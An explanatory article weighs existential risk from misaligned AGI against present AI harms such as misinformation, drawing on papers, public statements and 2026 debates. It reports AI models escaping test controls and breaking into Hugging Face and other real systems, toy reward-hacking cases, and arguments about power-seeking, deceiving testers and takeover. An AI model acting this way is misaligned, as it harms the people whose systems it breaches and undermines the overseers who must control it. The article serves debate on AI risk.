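# Existential risk from misaligned AGI and the present harms of AI: how the two are compared

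## What is being compared

A common claim about artificial intelligence (AI) is that a misaligned artificial general intelligence would do greater harm than today's misinformation, but less immediately. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, issued in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, draws a similar contrast. It urged governments and companies to confront the chance that future systems will threaten human existence, while they also "grapple with immediate AI risks like malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment". People who accept the claim and people who reject it often have different ideas of what "greater" means, even before they get to any disagreement about AI.

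### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Systems well short of AGI can also be misaligned. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* recounts how, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of the AI start-up Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had not intended the break-in and understood what had happened only afterwards.

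The damage at Hugging Face was limited. People worry that an AGI could fail in the same way and that nobody would be able to stop it. Much of that worry concerns superintelligence, a system that far exceeds every human in nearly every field. An AGI might help to build one by doing AI research itself.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, places it at the top of a scale of severity. Individual and local harms are at the bottom, and already reach thousands to hundreds of thousands of people. Catastrophic risks are in the middle, and affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow an eventual recovery. The threshold counts people affected, not people killed, so mass unemployment could qualify as well as the Black Death. An existential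 catastrophe allows no recovery. There is no past example of one, only scenarios in which advanced AI systems permanently take power from humanity, a totalitarian regime becomes impossible to remove, or everyone dies. The totalitarian scenario would not require misalignment, since a dictator could bring it about with perfectly obedient machines.

False or misleading information is called disinformation when someone spreads it on purpose and misinformation when they spread it by mistake. Grey and Segerie reproduce a chart of AI incidents whose notable entries include a fabricated video of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, surrendering. Whoever made the video was producing disinformation, while a viewer who believed it and passed it on was spreading misinformation. In arguments about AI risk, "misinformation" usually covers both.

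Misinformation is used here as the example of a bounded harm, one that may reach very many people but whose worst case falls far short of the loss of humanity. Calling it bounded is partly an assumption. Grey and Segerie put targeted misinformation campaigns on the lowest level of their scale, but they think sustained disinformation could bring down democratic institutions, which would move it up to the catastrophic level. Harms at both levels are still bounded. However, Grey and Segerie also list the erosion of shared knowledge among accumulative risks, in which many smaller harms together weaken society until it collapses irreversibly. Anyone who thinks this is likely will deny that misinformation is bounded and will see it as another possible cause of the same catastrophe that misaligned AGI could bring about.

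The two harms also differ in cause. When an AI system makes a fake video for a propagandist, it does what its user wanted. Grey and Segerie call this misuse and distinguish it from misalignment. A complete solution to misalignment would therefore not stop the propagandist, and might provide a more dependable tool. Work on one problem does not automatically help with the other, which is a good part of why people argue about priorities.

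### Four meanings of "greater"

One harm can exceed another in its worst case, its expected harm, or its urgency. The worst case is the most damage a harm could do, however improbable. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. Urgency can refer to the date when a harm would arrive or the last date for preventing it, and these may be years apart. For example, a town that expects a flood in twenty years and needs fifteen to build a dyke has five years to decide.

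Finally, work on one harm can deserve the next unit of money or attention more than work on the other. This depends on tractability (how much a given amount of effort reduces the risk) and on how much effort other people are already making.

The example of a house shows how these differ. Suppose the house is worth $300,000 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down in any year. Its roof also leaks, causing $1,500 of damage a year. The owner will replace the roof in two years regardless, so the leak can cause at most $3,000 of damage. A $30 smoke alarm would halve the expected loss from fire, and a $750 patch would stop the leak today.

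| Measure | House fire | Leaking roof |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | $300,000 | $3,000 |
| Expected harm over one year | $300 | $1,500 |
| Expected harm over thirty years | about $8,900 | $3,000 |
| When the damage comes | perhaps never | now |
| Damage avoided in the first year, per dollar of the next purchase | $5 | $2 |

At worst, a house fire does more damage than a leak, but the leak is more urgent and has the higher expected damage this year. The homeowner should still buy a smoke alarm first, because it does so much for its price, and then a patch for the leak. The priorities change as people spend money. So "we should now put more effort into X" does not follow from "X is the greater danger", and it can be true even when X is the lesser danger.

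The house example is easy in one respect, because both losses can be measured in dollars. There is a separate dispute about whether any common unit can measure both the spread of false videos and the end of humanity.

### A harm that is occurring and a risk that may never occur

A homeowner can measure a leak by putting a bucket under it, but has to estimate the chance of fire from the records of thousands of other houses, some of which burned. Misinformation is roughly like the leak, because there are cases to study, though its effects are hard to measure. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, documents more than 1,000 instances in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, according to Grey and Segerie. The count shows that harm is occurring, but it is much weaker evidence of how much, because it includes near misses and counts a car crash and a data breach as one entry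 each.

There is no record of how often civilizations survive building misaligned AGI, so any estimate of the probability of catastrophe has to rest on argument, expert judgement, or smaller events that may not be comparable. Waiting would not help much. If the catastrophe never happens, people will not be able to tell whether precautions prevented it or whether it was never going to happen. If it does happen, as Grey and Segerie point out, humanity cannot learn from the mistake and build better safeguards. They report that this irreversibility leads some researchers to favour prevention even when the probability is low, alongside work on current harms.

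A single event, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, can count both as a harm that has occurred and as evidence of a risk, and people disagree about which matters. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents so far "have generally been security incidents", and that better security practice may be the more attainable place to start. Some of the AI researchers Hall describes see the same incidents as early signs of a catastrophe. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has shifted its emphasis. In July 2026 it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems three times during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet, and it attributed this more to operations than to alignment. In September, after finding a fourth case, it stressed the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. These break-ins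 did little harm compared with what people fear from AGI. Their weight as evidence depends on whether the same tendencies would persist in far more capable systems, which the incidents alone cannot show.

Misinformation and the risk from AGI need to be compared over the same time horizon, because misinformation also includes future harm. Next year's fake videos are a risk in the same way that next year's house fire is. It would be unfair to compare one year of misinformation with the chance of catastrophe over all time, or decades of misinformation with the chance that AGI kills everyone by next summer. The choice of horizon can also change which expected harm is larger. In the table above, the order reverses when the horizon moves from one year to thirty, although nothing about the house has changed. Much the same can happen with AI. If the danger comes only from systems that nobody has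 built yet, a two-year horizon leaves most of it out, which almost guarantees that misinformation ranks as the greater harm. A horizon of a century includes the whole period in which such systems might appear, along with the people who would have been born in that period if no catastrophe occurred.

### From the 2023 statement to the dispute of 2026

The argument reached a wide public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that called for reducing the danger of human extinction from AI to be "a global priority alongside" other large threats, such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 100 professors of AI signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited living computer scientists, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement's preamble acknowledges "a broad spectrum of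 important and urgent risks from AI" and explains that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe ones.

The signatories made a claim about priority, the fourth sense of "greater", and gave no probability or time horizon. They placed extinction "alongside" other causes of mass death and did not rank it above misinformation. Many readers took the sentence as a ranking anyway. In June, an editorial in the journal *Nature* responded by calling for an end to talk of a future AI doomsday while AI was already posing risks.

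The dispute intensified again in autumn 2026. *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (Welch, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X on 8 September that he had left Anthropic. Coxon, who had earlier spent more than two years at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build a self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and often say so more plainly in private than to the press.

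Two researchers still at Anthropic backed Coxon within hours. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, set the three posts side by side. Coxon's time frame ran to the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10 percent "within the next decade". He rated the risk from existing models as low, but added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads work on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, wrote that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could come in the next few years. The posts cover three different periods and define the outcome in two ways, and only Hubinger gave a probability. His figure covers ten years, so it cannot be used as the probability Coxon or Marks had in mind, though news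 coverage tended to conflate the three.

VandeHei and Allen cautioned that nobody was calling AI an imminent threat; the warning was about systems that may soon be able to improve themselves. Coxon described the next year or two as "crunch time", but that urgency is about the deadline for acting, which falls well before the harm.

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) accepted the posts as evidence of what people at both companies believe, because Coxon had worked inside both. He sensibly treated the question of whether those beliefs are correct as separate, and he saw less reason to credit AI engineers with expertise about how the wider world works. He rejected the extinction scenario and argued that a constant focus on it had made AI's real and present harms worse, partly by drawing investors' money to the companies that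 give the warnings.

Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argued that the AI industry itself had imposed the story of extinction, and that the proper reply was to address this framing rather than the probabilities. In an October interview, Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru called the claims overblown and described the situation as regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules that should restrain it. VandeHei and Allen had already responded to the suspicion of hype by reporting that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly frightened to them over several months. This is some evidence that those people were sincere, but it has no bearing on whether they are right, and the two journalists conceded that outsiders cannot check such warnings.

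The management scholar Ethan Mollick took a milder position in November. "Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse," he said in an interview with Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, but he complained that the subject leaves no room for anything else, such as what AI will do to jobs. Mollick can consistently accept Coxon's worst case, and even some of the probability Coxon gives it, because his complaint is about what gets public attention now. But Marcus denies that the catastrophe is at all likely in the period Coxon named, and shifting attention to other harms would not settle that disagreement.

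Some people in this debate think preventing a catastrophe from misaligned AGI should come first, because the loss would be irreversible and larger than any other. Others prioritize present harms, because people are already suffering them while the catastrophe remains a conjecture. A third group thinks the two need not compete, because a society can work on several risks at once.

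## The case for treating misaligned AGI as the greater harm

People who rank misaligned AGI above present harms do so mainly because humanity might never recover from it. Philosophers have set out the reasoning in several ways. Among the versions that *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews is a four-premise argument by Leonard Dung that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used six premises and asked how likely each was if the earlier ones held. For a comparison with misinformation, five are enough:

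1. People may build AGI.
2. The AGI may be misaligned.
3. A misaligned AGI may gain enough power to disempower humanity, and use it.
4. The loss would be total and permanent.
5. Anyone who wants to prevent the loss has to act beforehand.

The conclusion is that preventing this catastrophe should come before work on harms, such as misinformation, that a society can survive and then repair.

The first three premises are only about what may happen, but the conclusion requires at least a rough estimate of how likely it is. If someone gives each of the three an even chance, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all three hold is one in eight. So a person can find every step fairly plausible and still think the catastrophe unlikely. Defenders of the argument mostly accept this, but reply that the loss in premise 4 is so large that even a low probability is enough to support the conclusion.

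The premises also leave out tractability, which Carlsmith deliberately set aside. Even if all five are true, an additional dollar might still do more good if spent fighting misinformation.

### Which premise each objection attacks

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then sort the ways humanity might survive by which premise fails. The first fails if technical obstacles keep AI from becoming that powerful, or if governments ban the research. The second fails if powerful systems turn out to have goals compatible with human survival, or if people oversee them well enough to catch and disable the dangerous ones. Anyone confident of survival should have some idea which of these will happen, and someone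 counting on a ban has reason to campaign for one.

Many people doubt premise 2 because developers choose what they build, and a company that unleashed a catastrophe would ruin itself. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answer that developers have less control than this suggests. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, developers reward some behaviour and adjust the system to earn more reward, rather than writing a goal into it. They may reward the wrong thing, as when a system rewarded for points in a boat-racing game learned to steer in circles collecting them and never won the race. Or the system may learn a goal that only happens to fit its training. One system learned to gather shields while monsters were attacking it, and kept gathering them where there were no monsters. These are toy cases, and how far evidence from current AI supports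 premise 2 is disputed, but they show that good intentions are not enough to give a system the intended goal. Competition may also push companies to release systems before they understand them, and a misaligned system might behave well until its release.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raise a more philosophical objection to premise 2. They argue that an intelligence general enough to threaten humanity would also reflect on its goals, and would not simply keep whatever goal it began with. The usual reply is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Bales and colleagues add that people have threatened large parts of humanity without examining themselves in this way. But they also report the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's point that real systems will get their goals from particular designers, data and training methods. The orthogonality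 thesis is about which goals are possible, so it is not much help in predicting which goals those will produce.

Premise 3 requires a reason why a misaligned system would seek power. The standard one is instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals are useful for nearly any final goal. A system whose only goal is to prove theorems could prove more of them with more computers, and could prove none if someone switched it off. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, defend this reasoning against two objections.

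The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that a system has reason to seek extreme power only if it would serve the system's goal better than moderate power, even after accounting for the effort and risk of getting it, and that often it would not. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a sufficiently superior AGI could take over with little effort or risk. They also expect developers to build systems with open-ended goals. An agent that wants to maximize pleasure can always use more resources, while one that wants to "have fun tonight" needs few. The other objection is that an AGI may have no overall goal, only habits that different situations trigger. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that anything general enough to count as AGI must be able to plan, and a planner would notice that power is useful.

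These replies depend a good deal on what "superior" means. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung define AGI as better than humans in virtually every cognitive capacity. If a system only matched people, trying to take power would be risky and might well fail, so Sharadin's objection is stronger in that case. Bales and colleagues describe two routes to power that do not need such a large advantage. Software is easy to copy, so many moderately capable systems could be powerful together. People may also choose to hand over control because the systems are useful, as when an army lets AI run its drones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung themselves call the argument credible but not yet established, and think establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

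Someone who accepts all this can still doubt premise 4. In *Charting the precipice*, a report for the research organization Rethink Priorities, Bernard (2023) raises the possibility that a power-seeking AI could end up like a strong foreign state, with its own interests but unable to dominate everyone else. That could be a disaster, though not a total one. Disempowerment also differs from extinction, which is why Carlsmith makes the badness of disempowerment a separate premise. He is concerned about systems that take power from humans after people have lost control of them, and he does not assume that humans should always keep power.

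One objection to Premise 5 is that no special preparation is necessary. In the version that Swoboda and colleagues (2025) reconstruct in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human frailty, and people already have other reasons to reduce the relevant frailties, so AGI scenarios need few resources of their own. They call the last step debatable, and it does look weak, because a general effort against carelessness would not teach anyone how to tell whether an AGI is deceiving its testers.

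Preparation could also backfire. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the danger that a few people will use an obedient AGI to subjugate everyone else. This would not make premise 5 false, but it would make acting on it riskier.

### Why the first failure may be the last

Societies usually tolerate a new danger until something goes wrong, then correct the problem. In *ASI existential risk* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), Nielsen (2025) thinks this approach has served humanity well. It went badly with asbestos and leaded petrol, but he says that for each such case there are thousands of innovations where existing institutions largely overcame the early problems. The hole in the ozone layer led to the Montreal Protocol, and the spread of nuclear weapons led to the non-proliferation treaty.

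Correcting mistakes after they happen requires that somebody be left to correct them. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom observed that people's instincts and customs about danger come from disasters that have happened many times, such as car accidents, earthquakes and epidemics. Each of these killed people but left survivors who could learn from it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently, contrasts superintelligence with cybersecurity, where people can recover from a mistake. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into their premises, lists this contrast as an explicit step in his reasoning.

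When a bridge collapses or a rocket explodes, Carlsmith notes, the damage is limited and then stops. Aircraft became safe over a long history that included many crashes. He thinks a power-seeking AI system is more like an engineered virus that has escaped from a laboratory, because it could copy itself and become harder to contain the longer it was loose. Unlike nuclear contamination, which is also hard to clean up, it would plan against the people trying to contain it. Carlsmith concludes that AI has to meet a far higher safety standard than usual, just as a building that holds a virus able to kill nearly everyone should withstand a nuclear attack even though a bridge need not. He finds the human safety record at high-security laboratories and nuclear facilities far from comforting.

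The obvious reply to the argument from irreversibility is that a catastrophe would not be the first failure. Weaker systems will misbehave before stronger ones do, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, and people can learn from that. Irreversibility alone does not answer this reply, but the reply depends on capabilities growing slowly enough for institutions to keep up, and on the small failures resembling the large one. Nielsen doubts that institutions will have the time. Carlsmith gives a reason to doubt the resemblance. As systems get better at predicting the results of their actions, they should make fewer of the mistakes that get them caught, so bad behaviour could become rarer in tests while the danger grows. He allows that detection may improve as well, and it is hard to say in advance which will improve faster.

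Misinformation leaves more room for correction than misaligned AGI does. After a fabricated video has deceived people, journalists can expose it, and platforms and legislatures can change their rules before the next one appears. Some of the harm is permanent, as when a false report persuades someone to refuse a treatment and that person dies, but society can still respond. Work on misinformation can therefore do good after a failure as well as before it, while work on misaligned AGI may do good only beforehand.

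### Price's rule

An irreversible loss could still be too improbable to worry about. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) proposes the rule that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, thinks people know this in aviation and zoo keeping but forget it in public debate, so he gave the rule a slogan to make it as familiar as "correlation is not causation". He wrote the paper in response to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called for an end to talk of an AI doomsday.

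His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Elastic seals in the booster rockets, called O-rings, failed after a very cold night. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had foreseen the problem months earlier. The day before the launch, Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues argued for hours against launching. Their managers agreed at first, then overruled them when NASA officials objected. NASA's management said it aimed for a one-in-100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, but NASA's engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the chance was about one in 100.

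The *Challenger* disaster killed seven people, but an AI catastrophe could kill eight billion, so Price suggested using a much safer activity, commercial aviation, as the comparison. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. Price would treat that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species.

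It is not clear why the limit should be set there. If the acceptable probability falls in proportion to the number of deaths, NASA's target of one in 100,000 for seven people becomes about one in 114 trillion for eight billion. Nobody could show that any powerful new technology meets such a standard. Price's rule implies that the acceptable probability should fall as the number of deaths rises, but not by how much, which matters a great deal when the stakes are this high. It is also unclear what event the limit should apply to. Flights happen many times a day, but the corresponding event for AI could be the release of one model, a year of research or the whole transition to AGI.

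Price also uses the rule to decide who bears the burden of proof. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who says that an emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In each case, the heavier burden falls on the side whose error would be worse. With AI, Price thinks the worse error is to dismiss a real danger of extinction, so he puts the heavier burden on those who want to set the danger aside and asks whether they have allowed for the chance that they are wrong. He judged that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to reach the certainty required.

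The unequal burden is a sensible rule for deciding what to dismiss, but it is less helpful for setting priorities. Someone could do everything Price asks, taking the danger seriously and paying for research on it, and still think that most of the money should go to present harms. Price does not claim otherwise, and he wants people to work on both.

The comparison with *Challenger* also makes warnings about AGI seem better supported than they are. Boisjoly could name the part that would fail and the weather that would make it fail, and he and his colleagues had designed the system. Nobody has yet built the systems that AI researchers are worried about. Price admits that these researchers' expertise is less direct. He argues that the evidence differs only in degree, since nobody had run large trials on the shuttle either, and that people who manage risks often have only rough expert judgements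 to work with. That is true, but the difference in degree is large.

### Pascal's mugging

If the bar keeps falling as the stakes rise, Price's rule seems to forbid almost everything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A man asks a passer-by for his wallet and promises to return with an enormous reward. The passer-by is nearly sure that the man is lying, but the man can keep increasing the promised reward until even a minute chance that he is honest outweighs the wallet. Anyone who multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability has to hand over the wallet, and then has to obey whoever makes the most extreme claim. In the same way, a sufficiently terrible prediction about a new technology could stop any project.

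Price calls this a reasonable point and replies that people should rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm. Several of AI's leading scientists have raised this one, and they have expertise that a stranger in the street lacks. He adds that the objection hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities people claim for disaster are far from tiny. Evan Hubinger, for example, put the figure at more than 10 percent within a decade. People would ground an aircraft with a one-in-ten chance of crashing without needing a theory of small probabilities.

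This answers the objection as long as the estimates are roughly right, but Gary Marcus thinks they are not. Price could ask Marcus how sure he is, and with the bar at one in 10 million, hardly anyone could honestly claim to be sure enough. But the argument would then rely on small probabilities. The unequal burden of proof matters most when the risk may be very small, and the reply to Pascal's mugging doesn't work if the risk is that small.

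Even if catastrophe is likely, any particular effort to prevent it may also have little chance of succeeding. The danger might be one in ten, and a given research project might lower it by one part in a billion. Whoever funds the project is then acting on a tiny chance of making a difference. People often do this sensibly, for example when they vote. But the smaller the chance, the more the case depends on what is at stake, which for many of its defenders includes everyone who might live in the future.

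### Future generations

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare a war that kills 99 percent of humanity with a war that kills everyone. He thought the second many times worse, even though it would raise the death toll by only about one percent, or 80 million people in a population of about eight billion. His reason was that survivors of the first war could rebuild over some centuries, while the second would end humanity, along with art, science and everything else that people do.

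Bostrom estimated the expected loss from an existential catastrophe at more than 10<sup>16</sup> human lives (ten million billion), even without space travel or minds that run on computers. Lowering the probability of such a catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad quotes this calculation in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* in order to dispute it. On Bostrom's figures, the harm from misinformation is negligible by comparison unless misinformation itself makes extinction more likely.

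Some people reject this reasoning because they do not think anyone is wronged by never coming to exist. The reasoning also assumes that the future would be good. Bernard mentions that the suffering of farmed and wild animals might outweigh everything else in it.

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, accept that the long-term future matters but deny that ensuring survival is the only way to influence it. They dispute Bostrom's principle that people who care equally about all times should aim solely at reducing existential risk. They argue that the principle would be right if nearly all likely futures lay at one of two extremes of value. If many lie in between, other efforts can also do lasting good. This could help the case for working on misinformation, because someone who believes that sustained disinformation would leave institutions worse for centuries can argue that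 countering it has some of the same vast stakes as reducing existential risk.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad grants Bostrom's side its moral assumptions and questions the arithmetic. The model in *High risk, low reward* (2023) gives every century of human life the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. Humanity gets the value of a century only if it survives that century. It survives the first with probability 1 − *r*, the first two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

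*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

This comes to only four times the value of one century if the risk is 20 percent per century, but 999 times if the risk is 0.1 percent.

Suppose people reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Survival is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for later ones, or *v*/*r* in total. The gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which does not depend on *r*. The table shows the calculation for a 10 percent cut in this century's risk.

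| Risk per century | Added chance of surviving this century | Value if humanity survives this century | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 percentage points | 5*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 2% | 0.2 percentage points | 50*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.2% | 0.02 percentage points | 500*v* | 0.1*v* |

When the risk is high, reducing it by a given fraction removes more risk, but humanity will probably not last long afterwards. These two effects balance exactly, so a higher estimate of the risk does not strengthen the case for such a reduction. A higher estimate weakens the case for reducing the risk by a fixed number of percentage points. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.5*v* when the risk is 0.2 percent per century and 0.005*v* when it is 20 percent.

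A century contains about 10 billion lives if eight billion people are alive at any time and each lives for 80 years. On that assumption, and with a 20 percent risk per century, cutting this century's risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth about 500 lives in Thorstad's model, compared with at least 100 million in Bostrom's.

Even in the model behind Thorstad's objection, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk is worth a billion lives, and it is hard to imagine a campaign against misinformation that would do as much good. Because the model removes the astronomical multiplier, the ranking depends on how much risk a given effort removes. Thorstad gives the example of an action that reduces the risk by one trillionth. On the figures above, that is worth less than a year of one person's life, and he suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more. He also allows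 that some work on existential risk could be justified by its benefits to people now alive alone.

Thorstad also tries more generous assumptions. If a century's value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5*v* at a 20 percent risk per century and 50*v* at 0.2 percent. If value grows with the square of that number, the gains are 4.5*v* and 49,950*v*. Growth therefore raises the value of cutting risk far more for those who think the risk is low than for those who think it is high. Without growth, even an action that cut the risk by a tenth in every future century would gain only five ninths of *v* if the risk began at 20 percent.

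### If the danger passes

These results depend on the risk staying high for ever, and many people who worry about AI expect it to fall. *Extinction risk and longtermism* contrasts the danger from superintelligence with the danger from asteroids, which accumulates for as long as humanity is exposed to them. The danger from superintelligence may belong to a transition, and may not persist if humanity gets through it.

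Suppose the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent in every later century. Surviving this century is then worth *v* plus 999*v*, or 1,000*v*. A 10 percent cut in this century's risk still adds two percentage points to the chance of survival, but the gain is now 20*v*, which is 200 times what it was before.

Thorstad accepts this and shows that the gain shrinks quickly as the dangerous period gets longer, from 16*v* if the period lasts two centuries to 2.8*v* if it lasts ten. At fifty centuries it is back to 0.1*v*, because humanity would almost certainly die out before reaching safety. A large gain also requires the later risk to be very low. If that risk is 1 percent per century instead of 0.1 percent, the gain for a two-century period drops from 16*v* to 1.6*v*. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who faces the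 same odds every day for a year. It makes sense for the first person to spend heavily on staying alive, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough or soon enough. If it is high now because technology has become so destructive, more advanced technology could well make it higher. He finds the hope that humanity will grow wiser too vague to support such a large drop. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but a few colonists on Mars could hardly stop a superintelligence that had taken control of the Earth. However, Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period, because he lacked the space to address the difficult questions it raises. Many people who worry about AGI have that possibility in mind, so his paper does not refute their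 version of the reply.

Bernard lists 18 premises that version may need, including that an aligned AI would be able to solve the other existential risks and that people would face a high risk from misaligned AI before then. He considers it reasonable to give the whole story a low probability, and warns that anyone who relies on it alone must at least be comfortable acting on a chance below 1 percent.

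Even a 1 percent chance that the risk will fall after this century changes the result. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure that the risk will stay at 20 percent forever, but thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it will fall to 0.1 percent after this century. A 10 percent cut in this century's risk is then worth about 0.3*v*, three times as much as without that chance. If the later risk would be 0.01 percent, the cut is worth 2.1*v*, and nearly all of that value comes from a future that the person is 99 percent sure will not happen. Someone who dislikes the logic of Pascal's mugging may be uneasy about that. But 1 percent is far higher than the chance that the mugger is honest, and it is ten times the yearly chance of fire that led the homeowner with the leaking roof to buy a smoke alarm.

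## The case for dealing with present harms first

People who put present harms first start with those whom AI systems are already harming, and rarely argue about how long humanity will last. Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, make this case in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Scientific American, 2023). They list wrongful arrests, defamation, deepfake pornography (fabricated sexual images of real people) and routine discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They consider these harms the real threat from AI and dismiss talk of the end of humanity as hype.

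People who want to deal with present harms first use four arguments, about evidence, justice, tractability and the interests of AI companies. Many use several, but a person can find one convincing and reject the rest.

### Studying harms and forecasting them

A researcher who suspects that a facial recognition system makes more mistakes with Black faces can run it on a set of photographs, count the errors, and repeat the test after the company changes the system. Nobody can run such a test on an AGI, because none exists. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 *Noema* essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, bases much of its case on this contrast. Researchers have published rigorous studies of present harms, along with possible solutions. Forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they reach, because "the unknowns grow exponentially" in such a fast-moving field, and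 Richards and colleagues think it impractical to plan around distant forecasts.

Expertise in AI may not help much in predicting an existential catastrophe. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares AI experts to a physician, who reads a scan far better than an eight-year-old but may be no better at foreseeing an apocalypse. Müller and Spielkamp argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, that putting numbers on such forecasts creates false precision. Anyone can measure how often a coin lands heads, but a survey of AI researchers about an unprecedented event only collects personal judgements.

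Richards and colleagues also think people will get plenty of warning. AI systems depend on humans for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence that killed everyone would destroy its own support. To do without people, it would need automated mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories. At each step towards such an economy, people could see the danger growing and intervene. Until then, Richards and colleagues would fund some research on extinction but would not make it a global priority.

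The trouble with this argument is that it also depends on a forecast of AI progress. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, advised policymakers to spend most of their effort on more urgent risks and to deal with existential risk as general intelligence came closer. It found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician, and inferred that there was still plenty of time. In October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn reported in *TasteVal* that Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. This result undermined the commentary's forecast little more than a year after it was made, though it does not show that a catastrophe is near.

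Checkpoints are useful only if people notice them, agree about what they mean and still have time to act. If preparations take fifteen years, they have to start before the danger is visible. A superintelligence might also persuade people to build the factories for it. Richards and colleagues would prepare for that by countering the manipulation that scammers already carry out with AI. This is worth doing anyway, but defences against today's scams might not work against a much better manipulator.

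People who would deal with present harms first also compare AI with asteroids, on which governments spend little because a large strike is so unlikely. But astronomers have evidence that the asteroid risk is low, because they can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth. There is no such record for AGI, so nobody knows how high the risk is.

Some defenders go further and judge the size of present harms by the fact that they are real. Werdmuller (2023), in *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, quotes the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, who considers AI systems with demonstrated harms more dangerous than hypothetical "sentient" ones "because they are real". The fact that a harm is real is a good reason to act on it, but it does not make the harm large.

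### People who have a claim now

Present harms often fall on people with little power to resist them. Hanna and Bender mention poor people who lose out when officials hand decisions to automated systems, Black and Indigenous families who face more intense policing, and workers whose employers use algorithms to underpay them. Contractors do repetitive and often traumatic work labelling toxic material so that chatbots will avoid producing it. A catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill technology executives, so influential people already worry about it, whereas a wrongly arrested man may have only a public defender to help him.

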